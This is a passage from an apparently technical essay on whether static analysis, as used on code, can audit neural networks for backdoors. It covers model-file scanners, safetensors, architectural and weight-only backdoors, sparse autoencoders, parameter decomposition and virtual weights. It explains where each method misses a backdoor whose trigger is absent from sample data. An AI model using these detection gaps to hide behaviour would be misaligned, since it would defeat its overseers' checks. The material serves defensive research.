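Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested three of the same scanners on a larger collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, along with a new scanner of their own:

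| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner managed to scan, which makes PickleScan's results look better than they are. Seven malicious files in the collection are packaged in ways that none of the three older scanners could open, so they do not count as misses.

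Fickling's results differ so much between the studies that its settings probably matter. Qin and colleagues attribute its false alarms to a default list that permits only a few built-in names, whereas Trail of Bits tested Fickling with its list for machine-learning files. In Ali and Case's test, Fickling also failed to parse PyTorch's archive formats.

Like CodeQL's, many of the other false alarms occur because the scanner recognises a function but not the purpose of the call. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of image models, uses it to rebuild its layers. DITTO simulates the loading process without making any risky calls, records how the file would use each imported function, and gives the relevant steps to a language model to assess. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano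 but classified every file correctly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, comes closest to the template from code analysis. It uses Joern to build a code property graph of the machine-learning library, not the model file. It uses the definition of a model's class to work out which functions a file needs to rebuild a model of that class, and its loader blocks all others. PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, also stopped every malicious file but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones.

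### Removing the code from the file

A simpler solution is a file format that cannot contain instructions. A safetensors file has a header listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by raw numbers. It cannot import or call a function, so loading the weights does not run code supplied by whoever made the file. This removes the risk that pickle scanners are meant to detect. However, Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation notes that the format doesn't check the values of the numbers.

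Pickle is still in use, though. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Converting a model doesn't necessarily remove the old file, either. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 98.7% of repositories converted with Hugging Face's tool still had their PyTorch files.

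### What a computation graph can reveal

Malicious behaviour can also be built into the architecture, as extra operations that have no effect on most inputs. Using a safetensors file does not prevent this, because the file does not contain the architecture, but inspecting the graph can help. ONNX supplies a tool that checks only whether a graph follows the format's specification, so a reviewer also has to compare the graph with the developers' intended architecture. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), this comparison can flag additional layers, unexpected gating and custom operators. It often misses malicious logic that is closely interwoven with the normal operations, and it requires a reliable record of the intended design.

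Some properties can be proved from the graph alone. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and a tampered architecture could leak one user's data into another's output. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that traces each user's data through the graph and proves that the requests stay separate. This is taint analysis, with one user's input as the source and the other users' outputs as the sinks.

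The checker also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that mix users' data by accident. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which rounds numbers to save computation. If the rounding scale depends on the whole batch, one user's input can slightly change another user's result.

The proof works because data from two requests can mix only if some operation combines them, and every operation is visible in the graph. Checking this doesn't require knowing what the network has learned.

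### Two checkpoints with the same tree

Most harmful behaviour does not need any unusual operation. Suppose the inputs to the small network above are all 0 or 1, and its weights make it compute

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + w · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

The second ReLU is zero unless all four inputs are 1. One checkpoint has w = 0 and the other has w = 10. The numbers are illustrative, but training could in principle produce either set.

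| Input | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 12 |

The two networks agree on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. If a score above 5 unlocks something, the second network has a backdoor.

Because the two checkpoints share an architecture, their syntax trees and computation graphs are identical. Their `data.pkl` files are also identical, since they contain only names, shapes and instructions for rebuilding the object. Apart from the archive's checksums, the checkpoints differ only in one number in the raw file `data/2`. If both were converted to safetensors, their headers would be identical too.

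A scanner that uses only the tree and the graph receives the same input for both networks, so it must give them the same verdict. It either misses the backdoor or raises a false alarm about the harmless network. Tang and colleagues found a less serious problem with CodeQL, which flagged vulnerable and repaired code about equally often. The two versions in their test had different text, so a better query could in principle distinguish them.

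The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. *(A)iSpy* (2026) compared a clean image classifier with a tampered one and found that both had the same sequence of 49 nodes, tensor shapes and file size (42.65 MB).

### Analysing the constants as well

A tool could also write the weights into the syntax tree, as Fickling does with a short list. The two trees would then differ, with a leaf `Constant 0` in one where the other has `Constant 10`. However, a syntax tree records only the value of each constant, not what the values do in combination.

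The reply is right in principle, because the weights and the graph together determine every output. It even works in practice for the small network, where a reader can see that subtracting 3 from the sum of the four inputs gives a positive number only when all four are 1, and that w determines whether that result affects the output. But that network has only 13 numbers, most of them 0 or 1, and a short formula, whereas the classifier in *(A)iSpy* has roughly 11 million numbers, assuming four bytes each.

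Constants in ordinary code are easier to interpret than a network's weights because of the code around them. In `if user == "guest7"`, the variable's name and the comparison show what the string is for. Nearly every weight in a network multiplies one activation and contributes to a sum, so an inspector can infer little about its purpose from its place in the graph.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy avoids having to interpret them. A checksum can show that a file differs from the publisher's release, but a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because harmless further training also changes the weights. A checksum also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the release.

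Some methods do use the constants, which include the network's weights. *DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their weights, and other methods calculate limits on a network's output from the graph and weights together. The classifier's result doesn't show which input triggers the behaviour or which internal steps produce it, and a limit on the output doesn't explain how the network produces that output. To learn this from the weights, an analyst would first have to group them into meaningful units.

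## Splitting a network into units, and whether the split is unique

Two people who parse the same Python file get the same tree, and therefore the same units. The second premise requires a similar fixed rule for dividing any network into units that a reviewer can interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A syntax tree meets all three conditions relative to its grammar.

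### Neurons and superposition

The split of a network into neurons is unique and complete because the architecture fixes it, but many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated properties). *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of neurons a network has for its features.

Superposition gets around this limit by giving features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

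A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 2 for A, −1 for B and −1 for C. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

If A and B are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The later layer gets only half the strength of A and B. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Superposition also makes neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron's value changes when any of the three features appears.

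C has a loosely similar construct, the `union`, which stores several variables in the same memory. However, a union's declaration lists its variables, while a network has no such list of its features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such a list from the activations. It has an encoder, which turns the activations x into a longer list f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

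f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each position in f corresponds to one entry in the dictionary, and the matching column of W_dec is that entry's direction. The function σ prevents negative values and keeps most entries at zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes using many entries of f and is often just their sum, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the TopK variant, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the penalty is unnecessary.

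For the two-neuron layer, an ideal dictionary would contain the directions A, B and C. If the encoder and decoder both use these directions, all the constants are zero, σ is ReLU and λ is 0.1, the results are:

| Features present | x | f | x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| A and B, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

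In practice, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from a large amount of text, then work out what each entry represents from the passages that activate it.

A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its entries therefore describe what the layer does, whereas an autoencoder's entries describe what the activations contain at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, one entry can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that transcoders replace the layer with a function of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the result to the network's weights.

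Unlike a parser, both methods need activations, so someone has to run the network on sample text to obtain its units. If the sample never includes a backdoor's trigger, nothing in training favors a dictionary entry for it. The units also depend on the random seed and the dictionary size, two choices that have no counterpart in parsing.

### Changing the random seed

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order; only the seed differed.

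The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They made one pairing for the encoders and one for the decoders, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

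Only 42% of the entries were shared. In a larger dictionary of 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched entries still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest entry in another dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

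*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. In their own tests, both smaller dictionaries and ReLU increased the overlap between seeds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. This is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the network was different, the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

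They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

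JumpReLU gives each dictionary entry its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero. The ReLU dictionary was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features had little effect on the network's predictions. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to rare surface patterns. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

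This is less reassuring for a safety review than for a study of typical behaviour. A backdoor may well be triggered by a rare string, and a feature that detects the trigger would have almost no effect on average. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test networks with backdoors, but their results suggest that such a feature could be among the less reproducible ones.

They also found that unstable features are not simply noise. Individual directions varied from run to run, but together the unstable directions in each dictionary covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, many pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally well. In an artificial dataset with known features, autoencoders reliably recovered 80 features whose directions were spread across the whole space. Another 20 features had directions in a single plane, and the autoencoders recovered the plane but generally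 not the individual features. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real network.

Reproducibility is at least some evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. They then built new dictionaries from features that recurred across many runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries did. A reviewer could therefore get a more reproducible list of units by training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur.

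### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. To find out what the extra entries contribute, they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an inserted entry improved the reconstruction, it held information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already held the same information, so the combined dictionary represented it twice.

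They found entries of both kinds. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match among the smallest dictionary's 768 entries. When this phrase was present, reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smallest dictionary but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

Larger dictionaries miss less, but their entries are often not atomic. In feature splitting, several narrower entries replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three entries in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

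Entries can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", uses only one at a time, so a penalty on active entries favours it.

The same thing can happen with features A and B in the two-neuron layer. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps only its largest entry, and its dictionary has a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can then reconstruct "A and B together" exactly from that one entry, although the network has no fourth feature.

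Leask and colleagues tested whether real entries are combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given explanations of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means many entries contain something that combinations of the smaller set don't capture.

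Feature absorption creates a different problem. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one entry for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". When "lion" appears, the specific entry can activate without the general one, so a rule that relied on the general entry would miss a word it appears to cover. A safety rule that relied on an entry for requests about weapons could similarly miss requests about one particular weapon.

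Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. This is sensible for research, but a parser has no such setting, and two reviewers who choose different sizes will check different lists of units.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

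W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here u_c and v_c are lists of numbers, and Δ is whatever the components don't account for. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that v_c determines what information a component reads from the input and u_c determines what it writes to the output.

A matrix can be split into a sum of components in many ways. For instance, the matrix that leaves every point on a plane unchanged is the sum of a component for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical axis, but it is also the sum of the components for any other pair of perpendicular axes. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, usually selects a single split by a fixed rule, without running the network, so it is the closest thing to a parser here. But its components are perpendicular and cannot outnumber the matrix's dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that it therefore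 cannot identify mechanisms in superposition.

Newer methods get around this by allowing more components and choosing among the possible decompositions according to how the network behaves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, as seeking simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The attribution-based method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then trains the k most important ones to reproduce the network's output. The stochastic method replaces the fixed k with a second network that learns which components matter for each input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this change and the simpler form of its components make the stochastic method more practical.

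The stochastic method checks its choices by randomly removing all or part of the supposedly unimportant components. Bushnaq and colleagues' successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the removals that change the output most. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant components at once. For example, if two components cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method should count both as important.

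Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition ended up with about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. They measured how well different selections of components predicted text without Δ. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model performed equally well.

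| Components used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The small set of important components thus reproduces only a fairly early version of the model. Results from tests with adversarial removals were also mixed. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions), but after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

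The results on feature splitting are much better. When the number of available components varied by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their entries at every dictionary size. Splitting does not help this method because the extra components would have to be removable in any combination. If several narrow components replaced one broad mechanism, partly restoring the supposedly unimportant ones would distort the output. The stable count removes one arbitrary choice, the number of components, though it does not by itself prove that the components are the same each time.

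Many components also have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In the second layer, a pair of components makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's interaction weakens that attention in all of those heads. Treating each head as a unit would split this single mechanism into pieces. However, some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

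These methods split the weights, but they are not fully static because they run the network on data to decide which components matter. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes less computation. That helps a reviewer who knows what behaviour to examine. But if the data lack a backdoor's trigger, the weights behind the backdoor don't affect the output on that data, so they could remain in Δ or in components that the method treats as unimportant.

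### Several explanations of one small network

Suppose reviewers agreed on the units. They might still disagree about what program the units carry out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR has many equivalent formulas, including:

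(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

These have different syntax trees when written as code, and anyone with the source can see which one the programmer used. Méloux and colleagues generated such trees to list candidate algorithms for the network, and found 56 formulas for XOR within their depth limit.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

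They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each possible match with interchange interventions, running the network on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from another input, and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons.

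The ambiguity increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the simplicity of the task. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so different logic gates can easily fit the same neuron. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although there was no clear further decline beyond four functions. The ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

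The criteria were also fairly permissive. A circuit passed if it worked with everything else removed. Bushnaq and colleagues also require correct outputs when the excluded parts are partly present, which would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough and suggest borrowing stricter requirements from causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a system.

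### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Causal abstraction needs a map from a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. The map is usually linear, so the variables correspond to directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task the network performs.

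The theorem's assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the result holds because a layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any intermediate value of the algorithm from them. If a researcher changes that value, the map can translate the change into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes every interchange intervention, but the map may be doing the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

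Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They used language models of several sizes and sentences in which, for instance, Kristi gives something to Juana and the model has to predict Juana's name. Their algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With a flexible non-linear map, even models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the algorithm perfectly.

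Two checks make such a result less likely. The match failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may also contribute part of the answer.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. A Python parser needs no such assumption, because the language definition specifies how programs represent everything.

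### Why code can have several representations

We may not be able to expect a unique split, since programs do not have a single correct description either. In Olah's comparison, a reverse engineer also has to work out where one variable ends and the next begins, and two decompilers may divide the same memory differently. Olah considers dividing memory into variables more important than dividing a program into modules, because a program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be "terrifying", while one written as a single giant function might be difficult to understand.

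Compilers, too, use several representations of the same program. They typically turn the source text into a tree, then into simpler instructions with a control-flow graph, and finally into machine code. The code property graph is useful because it combines different views. Méloux and colleagues give a similar example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations of a network are acceptable if each helps people predict or control it.

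These are good reasons not to reject dictionaries just because they differ. But the dictionaries aren't related to each other the way a program's representations are. A compiler derives each representation from the previous one by rules, and people can prove that a rule preserves the program's behaviour. For example, a compiler can replace `2 * x` with `x + x` because the two are equal for every value of x. A conclusion about one representation therefore carries over to the others. Physicists can likewise derive the Hamiltonian formulation from the Lagrangian one under standard conditions.

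There is no comparable proof relating two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network. Each reconstructs the network's activations only approximately, and their errors may differ. If a reviewer finds no feature for a suspicious phrase in one autoencoder's dictionary, another's may still contain one, as with "make sure" in GPT-2.

Parameter decomposition comes closer, because its components and Δ add up exactly to the original weights. Any two decompositions of a network therefore provably describe the same weights, but arbitrary pieces can also add up to those weights. The more useful claim, that a few components account for what the network does on each input, holds only approximately and only for the data researchers have tested.

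## Reading connections from the weights without running the network

The third premise requires a way to find the connections between features from the weights alone, whichever features a reviewer chooses. The usual starting point is the virtual weight, Elhage and colleagues' term for the direct connection between two layers of a transformer. They calculated it by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix. The two layers can be far apart, because whatever the earlier one adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer removes it.

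For two features, the calculation is a single dot product. In a transcoder, each feature has an input direction e, which determines what activates it, and an output direction d, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The virtual weight from feature i to a later feature j is

V_ij = d_i · e_j

For a given network input, feature i adds a_i · V_ij to the input of feature j, where a_i is the strength of feature i. Only a_i depends on the network input.

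A table of these virtual weights for every pair of features would be the network's counterpart to a program's dependence graph. In the C function `foo`, a query could follow data-dependence edges backward from `sink` to `source`. With the table, a reviewer could start at a feature for writing insecure code, list the features with large positive weights into it, and repeat this until they reached features that respond to particular words. Unlike a dependence graph, the table would also give the strength and sign of each connection.

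### Nine connections where three carry the function

The two-neuron layer with features A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, gives a small table. We assume the network writes and reads the features with the same three unit vectors and then applies a ReLU.

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

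The network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, and the three connections on the diagonal do that. The other six exist because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. As before, the ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is active, but when A and B are both active, the network outputs each at half strength.

A tool that lists edges would report nine, but only three of them implement the function. It would also make B appear to inhibit A, as if the network had learned that the two exclude each other.

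Dependence graphs for code also contain superfluous edges, for example when a tool can't tell which variable a pointer refers to. A more precise analysis can remove those edges, but the −0.5 in the table is already exact. B does weaken the reading of A, even though the connection has no use.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such connections in small trained networks that compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where WᵀW is the table of virtual weights. Their first network represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random seeds, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

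A reviewer cannot filter out interference weights by ignoring small weights, because interference weights and useful weights can overlap in size. They overlapped in a second toy model that Olah and colleagues built, which had to imitate a larger, sparsely connected network by squeezing 128 features into 16 dimensions. They also seem to overlap in real language models.

They considered two ways to define interference. One is the difference between the weight a network has and the weight it would ideally have without superposition. The other, which later work adopted, treats a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Applying either definition takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features form 10^14 ordered pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that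 large models will eventually need dictionaries with billions of features.

### A small language model with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text and code. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer. They left out normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include, so that they could multiply out every path exactly. The multiplication gave 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, over 100 times the number of original parameters.

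For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" instead points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is exact, but it harms the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimated it from the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to the score of an output token, the estimate is

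effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p · (1 − p)]

Here s is the source's activation, p is the probability the model gives the output token, and the average covers about 537 million tokens of text. Under this formula, a large weight can have almost no effect if the output token is very unlikely. When the source's activation is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a one-in-a-million probability contributes about 0.000002. A weight of 1 to a token with a 20% probability contributes 0.08, which is 40,000 times as much.

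Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. It tests interference more directly, but it takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues measured it for all the weights only in selected examples and used random samples otherwise.

Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every magnitude, so no cutoff on the raw numbers would separate them. Sometimes the largest weights were the right ones to look at. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to pieces of Arabic script.

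Sorting by effectiveness worked better. It moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and put "T" and "E" at the top. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Below that top range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Direct weights can also mislead because they leave out what a feature receives through attention. For one feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, attention supplies most of the activating signal, and the direct weights mainly stop the feature from responding to other kinds of whitespace. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position information arriving through attention nearly cancels their contribution. A reader who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude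 that position activates the feature.

The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, to see how small the table could become. The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit).

| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Keeping 15% still leaves about 50 million connections, more than half as many edges as Yamaguchi and colleagues' graph of the entire Linux kernel. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged the predictions. A better score would probably not help much, since 47.6% of the weights in a random sample were at least slightly helpful. By one estimate, though, 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. This estimate ignores any additional effects of removing many weights together.

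Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the cause, since the same model can have many connections between one set of units and few between another. If they are right, the third premise depends on finding a better set of units for the second.

A more serious problem for safety reviews is that both scores come from running the model on text. A reviewer who filters the table with them is therefore no longer doing static analysis, and the text may lack a backdoor's trigger, as a dictionary's training data may. If it does, s in the formula is always zero for a feature that responds only to the trigger, so every connection from that feature has an effectiveness of exactly zero and is among the first removed. The reviewer must either keep millions of meaningless connections or risk removing one that belongs to a backdoor. Static analysis of code involves a similar trade-off between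 false alarms and missed defects.

Olah and colleagues think that alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced and call for serious scrutiny of the idea. They mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A connection that ordinary text never uses may therefore still matter to anyone worried about deliberate attacks.

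Filters that work better or take less compute may yet appear. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, describes a method that learns which weights matter. The method ranked the weights of Olah and colleagues' toy model well enough that removing those it ranked worst gave a lower loss than the original model had. It too relies on data to rank the weights.

### Where reading the weights works

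Virtual weights are easiest to interpret at the two ends of a network, where the units are tokens and their meaning is known. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each feature's input direction by the token embeddings to find the tokens likely to activate it, and its output direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models had a similarly coherent set of output tokens, although the share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose.

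They then tested these readings by running the models. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a coherent feature changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparison feature did. The readings from the weights had therefore correctly predicted what these features do. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly recognised input tokens and features in late layers mostly predicted output tokens, so the middle layers are harder to describe this way.

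Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also described transcoder features from their weights. Their method, WeightLens, uses only connections that are much stronger than the rest, then runs the model to check that the suggested tokens activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions were at least as good as those language models produce from examples of activating text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the weights alone can be misleading for features that depend on context.

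Restricting the subject matter also helps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for answers ending in 5. In a result more relevant to safety, a feature for harmful requests in general received input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

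For features in general, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted V_ij = V_ij · average(a_i · a_j) / average(a_j)

This removed many meaningless connections from a feature for naming games, but it also gave prominence to connections with extremely small virtual weights. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero no matter how important the inhibition is.

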